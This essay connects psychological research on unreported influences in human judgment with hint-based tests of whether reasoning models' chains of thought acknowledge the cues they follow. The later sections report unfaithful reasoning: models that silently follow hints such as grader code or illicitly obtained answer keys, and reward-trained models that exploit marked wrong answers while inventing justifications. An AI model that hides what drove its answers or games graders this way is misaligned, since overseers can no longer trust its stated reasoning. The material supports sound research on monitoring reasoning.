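# What research on unacknowledged influence in human judgment predicts about verbalized hints in reasoning models

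## Hints, reports of influence and the conditions for correcting one

An unacknowledged influence is information that changes a judgment but does not appear in the judge's own account of it. Psychologists have studied such influences in people since the 1970s, mostly by changing one detail of a situation, measuring how judgments shift, and then asking people for their reasons. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. AI researchers now run much the same experiment on language models as psychologists ran on people, because reading the chain of thought would be a convenient way to find out what influenced an answer if it reliably included those influences.

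Researchers check this by introducing an influence themselves. Suppose a model answers C to a four-option exam question. A researcher adds the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" before the question and asks again, and this time the model answers A. The added sentence is the hint, and the switch from C to A is hint-following. The researcher then reads the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the professor and, if so, in what role.

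Whether a passage acknowledges a hint or only mentions it depends on the role it gives the hint in reaching the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used this hint but replaced the user with a professor, because a user's opinion influenced the models of the time less. In one of its sample passages, DeepSeek R1 settles on an answer "as per the professor's answer". This is an acknowledgement because the text makes the answer depend on the hint. A Gemini model proposes to work backward from the professor's choice, which also counts because it shows the dependence, though without stating it. A Qwen model remarks that Stanford has smart professors and that this one picked D, then objects that D is too broad. Taken alone, that passage only mentions the hint, since it gives the hint no part in the answer. The paper presents all three as examples of a model articulating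 the cue.

Faithfulness generally means how well a stated account of reasoning matches what produced the answer. In hint tests, it means how often a model acknowledges a hint it followed, and counting every mention of the hint as an acknowledgement will inflate that rate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that a model may mention the hint in a final check of its answer even if the hint didn't affect its reasoning, so searching for a word like "professor" can mislead.

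### The counterfactual test

To judge whether a model reported an influence, researchers must first establish that there was one. A counterfactual test does this by comparing the model's answers to the same question with and without the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied this test to three small instruction-tuned models (ordinary chat models, not reasoning models) on school science and general-knowledge questions. Each model first answered without a hint. The researchers then randomly picked an option the model had not chosen, asked again with a hint pointing to that option, and analyzed only the cases where the model switched to it.

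The procedure is appealing largely because it needs no access to the inside of the model. However, a hint that agrees with the model's first answer may strengthen that answer without the comparison showing it. Chance can also affect the result, because many models give varying answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model changes its answer on 15% of repeat runs and spreads those changes evenly over the three other options. It will then choose the hinted option 5% of the time even without the hint. If the measured rate of hint-following is 20%, about a quarter of it could be noise. Running the unhinted question several times gives an estimate of that share.

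Psychologists can rarely test the same person with and without a piece of information, because the person remembers their first answer. They usually give the information to one group and withhold it from another. This shows that the information changed the group's average judgment, but not which participants it influenced, so a participant who denies being influenced might be right. A model can start each run with no record of the last, so a researcher can test a hint's effect on each question by running the model with and without it.

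A model that follows a hint is not necessarily making a mistake. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) sorts the ways in which psychologists demonstrate bias. The hint test resembles one of them, in which experimenters vary a cue and show that judges rely on it more than some standard permits. That standard is hard to apply here, because a Stanford professor's opinion is normally decent evidence and a student who deferred to it would not be acting foolishly. This particular hint is worthless because it was drawn at random, but the model cannot tell that from the prompt. A switch to the hinted answer therefore shows that the hint influenced the model, which is all a test of acknowledgement requires.

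Researchers also test faithfulness by altering the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. These interventions show whether the answer depends on the written steps, but not whether something outside the steps, such as a hint, shaped them.

### Mental contamination

The most useful account of the human side is *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke. They define mental contamination as an unwanted judgment, emotion or behaviour that results from mental processing which is "unconscious or uncontrollable". So a person who knows that something is affecting them still counts as contaminated if they cannot stop it.

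The word "unwanted" also matters, because people can usually name influences they would rather not have, whereas for a model the evaluator has to supply the standard. That standard is typically that the answer should rest on the merits of the question, and anyone who describes hint-following as contamination has already assumed it.

Wilson and Brekke distinguished contamination from not knowing, or failing to apply, a rule of good inference. MacCoun's examples of the latter include relying on a researcher's prestige or credentials, which is close to relying on the professor hint. That hint can produce the same switch to option A in two ways. A model that reasons "professors are usually right, so A" is following a policy, good or bad, that it could write down. If the hint instead makes option A seem oddly convincing, the switch is a better match for contamination.

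One of the two kinds of contamination is the unwanted result of automatic processing. The essay *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality* quotes Wilson and Brekke's discussion of the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. Gilbert, following Spinoza, argued that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it and reject it afterwards, with effort. The traditional view, which goes back to Descartes, is that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. In Gilbert's experiments, people whose attention was taxed had difficulty rejecting false statements. On his view, someone who reads that the answer is A begins by believing it and can reject it only with effort. The experiments on people don't establish whether language models process hints in a comparable way.

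The other kind is source confusion, in which people remember information but lose track of where it came from. A partner in a law firm hears from a competitor that a candidate is difficult, forgets the conversation, and later mistakes the thought for her own impression. MacCoun points out that this forgetting can be useful, for instance when the lost detail is the nationality of a study's author, but is more harmful when it is a caveat about method. Hint tests fit this pattern less closely because the hint stays in the prompt, but a chain of thought can keep relying on "A looks right" for many steps after it stops mentioning the professor.

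### What a judge needs in order to correct an influence

Wilson and Brekke held that a judge can undo an influence only if they are aware of it, are motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over the response to adjust it. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* gives a similar list for prejudice, in which motivation, awareness and the skill to regulate behaviour are all necessary. Wilson and Brekke's version is more helpful here because it lists knowledge of direction and size as a separate condition.

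Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002) updated the account in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* and illustrated it with a hiring decision. Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm, interviews Mr. Jones, a young African-American attorney, and immediately finds him arrogant and less brilliant than she wants. She decides that her impression is accurate and argues against hiring him, though she wonders whether his race affected her. Some invented numbers make it easier to apply the conditions to her case. Suppose she would have rated him 7 out of 10 had she not known his race, which is her blinded baseline, but she rates him 5.

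If Ms. Green lacks awareness, she leaves the rating at 5 and explains it by Mr. Jones's arrogance. Her explanation is specific and sincere, and a colleague would have no reason to object. Awareness here means noticing that her attitude toward Black candidates affected the rating, not just knowing that Mr. Jones is Black or what she feels about Black candidates. Hall and Payne (2015), in *Unconscious influences of attitudes and challenges to self-control*, reviewed the evidence on prejudice and found little evidence that people hold attitudes they cannot detect in themselves, but much stronger evidence that attitudes affect people's judgments without their noticing. Ms. Green could therefore describe her attitude accurately and still miss its effect on her rating.

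Suppose instead that she notices and does not care, or does not care enough to reopen the question. The rating is again 5. She can now choose what to tell her partners, and may well tell them the story about arrogance. Hall and Payne describe a 2005 experiment in which the psychologist Jason Nier led half of the participants to believe that the experimenter would detect any misrepresentation of their racial attitudes. Self-reports correlated with an indirect measure of attitudes in that half but not significantly in the other, so some people who seem unaware of their attitudes are reluctant to report them.

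Once she is motivated to correct, the hardest condition is knowing how much to correct by. She has to guess, because she has never seen the 7 she would have given without the influence. According to *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments* (Khan, Dang and Mack, 2014), people consult their own naive theory of how such a bias works and adjust by the amount it suggests. In symbols, if the baseline is *y*, the real influence *b* and the judge's estimate of it *e*, the corrected judgment is *y* + *b* − *e*. With *b* at −2, an estimate of −1 gives Mr. Jones a 6, which is undercorrection, and an estimate of −3 gives him an 8, which is overcorrection, at the expense of some other candidate. If she believes she has been favouring him, she will push the rating below 5. In each case she can truthfully report having corrected for bias.

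Khan and colleagues produced such a reversal with 130 female students, who read a conversation in which a man responds to a woman's mediocre grades. In one version he asks whether she has thought of getting a tutor, which readers can take as helpful or condescending. Women with traditional views of gender rated him more favourably than women with egalitarian views did. When the instructions asked readers to look out for anything that might bias them, without naming gender, the egalitarian women gave the more favourable ratings. Because there is no true rating of the man, the correction would have counted as successful if views on gender had stopped predicting the ratings.

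The last condition is control over the response. Ms. Green can easily write down a different number, but she may not be able to warm to Mr. Jones, and he may notice. Some responses are even harder to control. In Payne's task, participants saw a photograph of a face, which they were told to ignore, and then had to identify an object quickly as a gun or a tool. They mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one. Control also takes attention. Khan and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Sczesny and Kühnen in which participants with no other task rated men and women as equally competent leaders, while those occupied with a second task rated men higher. The first group had apparently corrected for a stereotype without being prompted.

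The same failures would show up differently in a hint test. There, "motivation" has to mean whatever instruction or training pushes a model to set hints aside.

| Condition that fails | What the chain of thought might contain | What the comparison with unhinted answers would show |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Reasons for A drawn from the question, with the professor absent or only mentioned | A switch to A |
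| Motivation | An open acknowledgement, or silence | A switch to A |
| Direction and size | A resolution to discount the professor | A weaker pull towards A over many runs, or avoidance of A |
| Control | A resolution to disregard the professor | A switch to A all the same |

Avoidance of the hinted answer is easy to miss. If the hint always points away from the model's first answer, as in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a model that avoids whatever the professor recommends will repeat its first answer and appear unaffected by the hint. To detect overcorrection, an evaluator also has to hint at answers the model already gives and count how often it abandons them.

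Asking judges what influenced them can prompt a search that makes them aware of the influence, but it does not give them a wish to correct for it, an estimate of its size or control over their response. The search may also turn up a plausible reason that was not the real one. Sczesny and Kühnen's results suggest that judges can correct for an influence without reporting it. Whether an influence occurred, whether the judge reported it and whether the judge corrected for it therefore have to be established separately.

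### Four predictions

If this account is right, reports of influence should be partly accurate. Some influences involve deliberate thought, as when a person weighs a professor's authority and defers to it, and the person can report that reasoning. Others change how the options look before the person starts weighing them. Accuracy should therefore depend on whether the influence involved deliberation. Reports that were uniformly excellent, or no better than guesswork, would count against the account.

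Denials of influence should be unreliable, and more so than admissions. A judge may not mention an influence because there was none, because they did not notice it, or because they prefer not to say. Suppose a hint influenced 100 of 200 answers, and the judge acknowledges it in 40 of those 100 and wrongly reports it as an influence in 5 of the others. An acknowledgement is then correct 40 times out of 45, or 89% of the time. Of the 155 answers without one, the hint influenced 60, or 39%, compared with 50% of all answers. These figures are invented, and if the judge acknowledged nearly every influence, silence would be much stronger evidence that there was none, so the rate of acknowledgement needs measuring.

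The account also implies that warnings will often lead people to correct too little or too much. A warning makes the judge aware of a bias and perhaps motivated to correct it, but the judge must still guess its size. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2010), Wilson and Brekke surveyed studies of forewarning and found cases of no adjustment, too little, too much, and complete removal of the bias. In one of their examples, people primed with thoughts of kindness rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. People who realised that the thoughts had an arbitrary cause often rated the stranger as less kind than normal. Econlib comments that economists might take such a mixture as evidence of rationality, presumably because errors in both directions can cancel out. But they cancel only in an average over many judges, which doesn't correct any individual judgment.

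The wording of a warning probably matters as well. Khan and colleagues describe an experiment by Diederik Stapel and others in which people rated the weather of Midwestern cities after another rating task. A warning that named the earlier task led people to adjust their ratings whether or not the task's relevance was apparent. A vague warning did so only when the earlier task had also been about weather. Although Khan and colleagues note that this study has not been retracted, it is weak evidence because Stapel later admitted to fabricating data in other work.

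Finally, preventing exposure should work better than correction, because a judge who never receives the information doesn't have to notice, estimate or control its influence. Fath (2020), in *Exploring Preferences for 'Blinding' One's Own Judgment*, gives the example of a teacher marking an exam that has a multiple-choice part and an essay. The multiple-choice score is a valid clue to the quality of the essay, but a teacher who knows it may interpret every ambiguous sentence to fit the score, and so count the score twice. Fath advises marking each part separately and combining the marks afterwards, which keeps the information without letting it affect how the teacher reads the essay. This requires someone to know in advance what to hide. In a hint test the evaluator does know, and the run without the hint is already the blinded judgment. The prediction fails if judges who try to disregard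 a piece of information do as well as judges who never saw it.

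## How accurately people report what influenced them

The best-known evidence that people misreport influences comes from a shop. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the 52 participants chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers brought it up themselves, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part. (The second author is the Timothy Wilson who later described mental contamination with Brekke.)

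The shoppers may have denied it because it sounds silly, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. Embarrassment is a less likely explanation for their results on word association. They had 81 male students memorize word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name, for instance, a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

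In another of these studies, people noticed a connection but reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and acted warm in one version and cold and strict in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version rated his looks, mannerisms and accent as irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They denied that their dislike of him had affected those ratings and said that these traits had made them dislike him. The equivalent in a hint test would be a chain of thought that mentions the hint but misstates its role. It would conclude that the professor who suggested A must be right because the evidence favours A, when the evidence seemed to favour A only because of the professor's suggestion.

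### Influences that people wrongly claim

People also reported influences that Nisbett and Wilson could not detect. In one study, 152 students read an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description changed the average emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. In another study, students watched a documentary while someone ran a power saw in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, yet 55% said it had lowered at least one of them.

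These results are evidence against the prediction that admissions of influence are more reliable than denials. That prediction assumed that people rarely admit to an influence they did not have, but most people here did. The word-association study also counts against it. When asked directly about the memorized pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. For each of the eight expected answers, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number probably influenced, which they estimated from the extra expected answers. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. A ratio of 244% would mean, for example, that 22 students reported an influence when only about nine had been influenced.

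There are two reasons for some caution about the false claims. An experimenter who apologizes for the noise and asks whether it affected a rating encourages people to say yes. The noise may also have raised some people's ratings and lowered others', leaving an average effect of zero. The prediction might still hold for influences that people mention without prompting, but it is weak evidence of influence when someone says yes to a pointed question about a factor that sounds important.

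Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which would normally make the error rate unrepresentative. But they picked poorly, because most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did have one. They discovered the effect of position by accident, while trying to vary the smell of the garments.

### Explanations drawn from shared theories

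According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a judgment by asking whether a factor is the sort of thing that would produce it, not by remembering how they reached it. They answer from theories that they share with the people around them. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the guests weren't people he strongly disliked. His answer may be correct, but on this account that is because the theory happens to fit his case.

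Reports should therefore be accurate when the real cause comes easily to mind, is a plausible cause of the response and has few plausible rivals. A man who has just been hit by a stranger will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. Reports should also be more accurate soon after the event, because people later forget what was present and fill the gap from their theories. They should be especially inaccurate about what Nisbett and Wilson call the mechanics of judgment, such as the order or position of the options, or the contrast between one item and the last. People also easily overlook things that did not happen. An absence of friendly gestures may give someone the sense that an acquaintance dislikes him, and he may then explain that impression by something the acquaintance did.

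If people explain their own judgments from shared theories, an outsider with the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how the details had affected each judgment. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, estimated how such details would affect their own judgments.

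| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' estimates | Correlation of readers' reports with measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers' reports agreed with the observers' throughout, but they matched the actual influences only for judgments of intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count. The observers were equally accurate there, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter definition of awareness, under which people are aware of an influence only if they report it more accurately than an observer who has a general description of the situation.

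The definition has held up better than the data. Each correlation in the table rests on five pairs of averages, one for each detail. If the five details are treated as a sample of possible influences, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with true values from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averaging also hides the most important information, whether each reader knew what had influenced her. One reader may have known that the coffee put her off and another that it did not, but the mean combines their answers. In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to the statistics, and their reanalysis of the same experiment found clear evidence that readers did have access to what had influenced them.

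Agreement between readers and observers is also ambiguous, because two groups can reach the same answer in different ways. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that treating this agreement as evidence confounds the test, and that the original data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues that tell participants what response an experiment calls for. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), cite three later experiments from the 1980s in which people explained their own responses better than observers did. One was by Peter White, who in 1980 had published what he called a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson.

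### Whether position caused the choice

Newell and Shanks also dispute the stocking experiment itself, with an argument they credit to Smith and Miller. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair if it is no worse than the last. Because no pair is worse than the one before it, she ends up preferring the rightmost pair. Her rule concerns only quality, so if she says she chose on quality, she has described her decision correctly. Position affected her choice only by setting the order in which she looked.

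In their terms, position was a distal cause that led to the proximal cause, the comparison that settled the choice. The interviewers never asked shoppers whether they had compared each pair with the one before, which would have been necessary to show that they lacked insight. This account is plausible, since Wilson and Nisbett confirmed in a 1978 paper that people looked from left to right, and had themselves suggested that shoppers hold off from choosing the first thing they see. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, makes the related argument that sceptics have treated the causes of a decision process as the target of introspection, when the target should be the process itself.

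The shoppers also denied that position had made any difference. If the interviewers had rearranged the row, many would have chosen a different pair.

Their denial was therefore wrong about what would have changed the choice, which is what a hint test measures. A hint can work the same way as the order of the stockings. If a professor's opinion leads a model to examine option A first, and the model settles on the first option that seems good enough, its chain of thought can accurately describe the immediate cause of its answer without any sign of the hint.

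Newell and Shanks also argue that a test of awareness should be reliable (unaffected by, say, the wish to look good), relevant to what drove the behaviour, immediate, and sensitive, meaning that it gives people the best chance to retrieve what they know. Much of the older evidence of poor insight comes from tests that fail at least one of these criteria. In a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers, the importance they said they gave each piece of information correlated only 0.34 with the importance inferred from their stock selections. But such studies typically ask for one set of ratings at the end of a long series of judgments. When David Lagnado and colleagues asked people after every prediction how much they had relied on each cue, the ratings correlated strongly with the cues' actual influence.

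A study of British doctors that Newell and Shanks describe is stronger evidence, because it addresses the objection about shared theories. The doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each saw 12 bar charts showing how much weight different doctors had given to factors such as age and cholesterol, and picked the three closest to their own approach. They included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. The rules of their training, which Nisbett and Wilson had argued experts merely recite, would not help a doctor pick out her own chart from those of 11 colleagues who had learned the same rules.

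### Weighing homes and films

The most thorough test of how well people report their deliberate weighing of options is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which describes five studies with 1,144 American participants. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two options, each described by nine attributes. Two of those three used hypothetical rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to report it.

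The researchers then estimated from the choices how much each attribute had counted. In the textbook model of such choices, a person gives each attribute a weight *w* and values an option at *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉, where each *x* is the option's score on that attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. If someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else 0, a home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715 to her. A home that scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.48, so she chooses the first. With 100 choices, a researcher can work backwards from them to estimate the weights.

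Only 40% of participants chose by scoring the options on every attribute, weighting each score by the attribute's importance and adding up the results. Of the others, some considered only one attribute, some gave equal weight to every attribute they considered, and some looked at which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed everyone used the full weighted sum, which probably made people seem less self-aware than they were. Morris and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices and compared the fitted weights with the weights the person reported.

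The mean correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the means only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of the three shortcuts they had used and which they had not, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

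In the remaining two studies, 421 observers each saw all the choices of one earlier participant and estimated that person's weights and short cuts, with a cash bonus for accuracy. They had much more information than the observers in the job-application study, who had not read the file. Their estimates of the weights were still less accurate than the choosers' own reports. The observers' mean correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'. Because the choosers were more accurate than the observers, they were aware of their weights by Nisbett and Wilson's definition.

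People may not have relied on introspection for their accurate reports. Someone who has always hated small flats can report giving size a heavy weight without having noticed how they made their last 100 choices. Morris and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the accuracy, because people with more experience of renting or of films were no more accurate, and neither were observers who were demographically similar to the chooser. The second reason is weak, since two women of the same age and income can want quite different kitchens. Researchers can rule out this explanation more firmly in language models by training them to choose using randomly drawn weights, which untrained models could not guess in an experiment described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026).

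The studies also leave out the kind of influence that hint tests examine. Everything that influenced the choosers was in a table in front of them, and they had good reason to think it should matter. A follow-up that Morris and colleagues suggest would be much closer to a hint test. The experimenter would shift people's choices with something whose effect people could not easily predict, such as a subtle visual cue, and then ask them how their choices changed.

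Specialists expected less accuracy than this. Morris and colleagues described the task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the mean correlation for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, and senior faculty predicted 0.32. Only three people predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. For the short cuts, the experts' average prediction of 36% was almost exactly right. Accuracy also varied widely among the choosers, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured explained this variation, including how much insight people believed they had.

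### Eleven biases and a blind spot

Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, studied influences that people would not normally defend. In two studies, 727 participants did tasks that each induced one of 11 classic biases, including anchoring, the halo effect and the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Participants then said whether and how each bias had influenced them. Across the tasks, their reports correlated between 0.3 and 0.45 with the measured influence, and many participants were almost perfectly aware of how they had been influenced.

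People know something about their biases, though much less than they know about how they weigh attributes. A correlation of 0.3 to 0.45 means that their reports account for 9% to 20% of the variation in influence. The correlations probably overstate what people would have mentioned unprompted, because the participants were asked about each bias. In the word-association study, asking directly raised the share of students who credited the memorized pairs from almost none to about a third.

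Whether people are aware of an influence does not depend simply on whether it acts on high-level thought or low-level processing. *Introspecting visual biases* (Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips, 2026) reports that people successfully introspected three classic biases of visual perception that psychologists had widely assumed were inaccessible to introspection.

People can track their biases and still underestimate them. The psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues showed in 2002 that people rate themselves as less susceptible to common biases than the average person, a pattern known as the bias blind spot. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with 969 participants in Hong Kong and the United States and found a gap of one standard deviation between how people rated themselves and how they rated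 others. The gap was about a third as large for ordinary shortcomings such as procrastination and fear of public speaking. Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking inward, which turns up plenty of evidence of procrastination but none of bias.

Learning about a bias did not lead most people to see it in themselves. In another of Pronin's experiments, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read that people tend to do this. A large majority then insisted that their own ratings were accurate or too modest.

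The wording of the questionnaires may explain at least part of the gap. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the blind spot again with 1,057 participants and 18 biases, but they point out that the questionnaires begin by stating that people in general show the bias. A cooperative participant will then rate the average person as biased, while the statement leaves her own rating open. The ratings fit this explanation. In their first experiment, 74% of participants placed other people above the midpoint of the scale but only 50% placed themselves there, and self-ratings varied more from person to person. The overall gap was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

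The blind spot is compatible with the positive correlations in the 11-bias study, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the reports. If a bias shifts three people's estimates by 2, 4 and 6 points, and they report shifts of 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is perfect, but every report is too low and one person denies any influence. Hint tests usually score an acknowledgement as present or absent, so they would record that denial but miss that the reports were in the right order. A test that asked for the strength of each influence could capture both.

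### Predictions for different kinds of hint

People report best on what they deliberately weigh, and worst on incidental features that they would not consider a reason. They should report fairly well on the influence of a professor's stated opinion, because it is conspicuous and recent, and most people would accept it as a reason to choose A. If models resemble people, they should acknowledge such a hint fairly often when they follow it. They should also sometimes credit it when it made no difference, as readers of the Updike passage did with the messy crib. The runs that test for overcorrection, in which the hint agrees with the model's first answer, would also show how often this happens.

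Models should acknowledge a hint far less often when it influences their answer without giving a plausible reason for it. An evaluator might include several worked examples whose correct answer is always A, or move the intended answer to a favoured position in the list. Nobody would defend "the last four answers were A" as a reason for choosing A again, so the human evidence predicts that the model will justify its answer from the content of the question, just as shoppers cited the qualities of the stockings rather than their position on the table.

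The human studies give no clear prediction for hints that are conspicuous and plausible but improper to use, such as an answer key left in the prompt by mistake. A person who copied from the key would know it and might keep quiet, so their silence would reflect their willingness to report more than their awareness.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people overlook the real cause of a judgment when plausible but irrelevant factors are present, models should acknowledge a hint less often when the question supplies a reasonable argument for the hinted option, and more often when the option is so poor that only the hint could explain choosing it. An evaluator can test this by varying how strong the case for the hinted option is while keeping the wording of the hint the same.

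Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers can also be applied to reasoning models. A second model could see the question, the hint and the answers, but not the chain of thought, and guess whether the hint had changed the answer. If its guesses are as accurate as the first model's acknowledgements, reading the chain of thought doesn't help to tell whether the hint had an effect. The acknowledgements may still be true, just as the readers were right about what had shaped their judgments of intelligence.

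The usual way of scoring hint tests may make models' reports look less accurate than they are. Nisbett and Wilson argued that some biases exist only because people do not notice them, since anyone who knew that an item's position was swaying her would try to resist it. Noticing a bias sometimes leads to correcting it. If a model notices a hint, such as a professor's opinion, says so and sets it aside, it will keep its original answer, and a test that counts only switches to the hinted answer will exclude that run. The remaining runs will overrepresent unnoticed influences.

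## Whether reasoning models name the hints they follow

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased prompts toward one option, for example with a positional pattern in the worked examples or an answer attributed to an authority. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned them, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had not mentioned what influenced their choices.

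Turpin and colleagues tested ordinary chat models. In early 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* found that models trained to reason at length more often named the cues that influenced them.

### Six hints and two reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Richard Young later used the same six kinds of hint in *Lie to Me* but reworded them, mostly to make them more explicit. The last column gives the share of followed hints that the models in Young's study acknowledged, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

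| Hint | Original version (2025) | Reworded version (2026) | Acknowledged (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor indicates that the answer is A | A Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes it is A | 54% |
| Consistency | An earlier reply, written by the researchers, in which the model seems to have answered A | A statement that the model chose A in a previous conversation | 36% |
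| Visual pattern | A black square beside the right option in the worked examples and beside A in the question | The hinted option moved to first place | Not scored |
| Metadata | Data about the question, listing A as the answer | An answer key in similar data | 70% |
| Grader hacking | Computer code for marking the question, which accepts only A | A plain statement that the automatic grader expects A | 78% |
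| Unethical information | A notice that the model has unauthorized access to the system and that the answer is A | A statement that someone got the answer through unauthorized access to the key | 79% |

Averaged over the six hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints it followed and R1 acknowledged 39%. For hints that involved something improper, such as unauthorized access, Claude acknowledged 41% and R1 acknowledged 19%. Chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were substantially longer on average than those that did, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Both models also tended to acknowledge hints less often on harder questions.

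Chen and colleagues then tested whether training would make a model acknowledge hints more often. They reasoned that a model that needs its chain of thought to solve hard problems might write down more of what it uses. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The acknowledgement rate at first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training.

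In another experiment, models received rewards for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. They learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they acknowledged the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up a case for the wrong answer. For example, when asked which of four things increases cancer risk, a model might argue at length for fish because a hint had marked that option.

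The second result is weaker evidence about ordinary hint-following than the first. After being rewarded enough times for picking the marked option, a model may pick it out of habit, without any reasoning step that involves the mark. The human evidence predicts that the model would then report the mark's influence poorly, since people report best on what they deliberately weigh. Anthropic also notes that the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought, and that it may be harder for a model to leave out its real reasons on a task that requires one.

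### Correcting for chance

A model has nothing to acknowledge when its answer would have switched to the hinted option anyway. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the acknowledgement rate by a factor α, which lies between 0 and 1, and cap the result at 1. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use the same metric and write it as:

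normalized score = min{rate ÷ α, 1}

The rate is the share of switches to the hinted option in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. α can be understood as the share of those switches that the hint caused. If chance switches are spread evenly across the options, an evaluator can estimate α from the switches to unhinted options.

Suppose a hint is added to 1,000 four-option questions. The model switches to the hinted option in 200 cases, and in 80 it switches to one of the two options that were neither its first answer nor the hinted one. That is 40 switches per unhinted option, so about 40 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were probably also due to chance. The hint caused the other 160 or so, which makes α 160/200, or 0.8. If the model acknowledges the hint in 60 of the 200 cases, the raw rate is 30%, and dividing by α gives a normalized score of 37.5%. The cap matters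 only when acknowledgement is very common. Without it, 180 acknowledgements would give a score of 112.5%.

The correction is usually small for wrong hints. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, chance and small prompt changes made models switch answers 1% to 5% of the time, while the hints made reasoning models switch 10% to 30% of the time.

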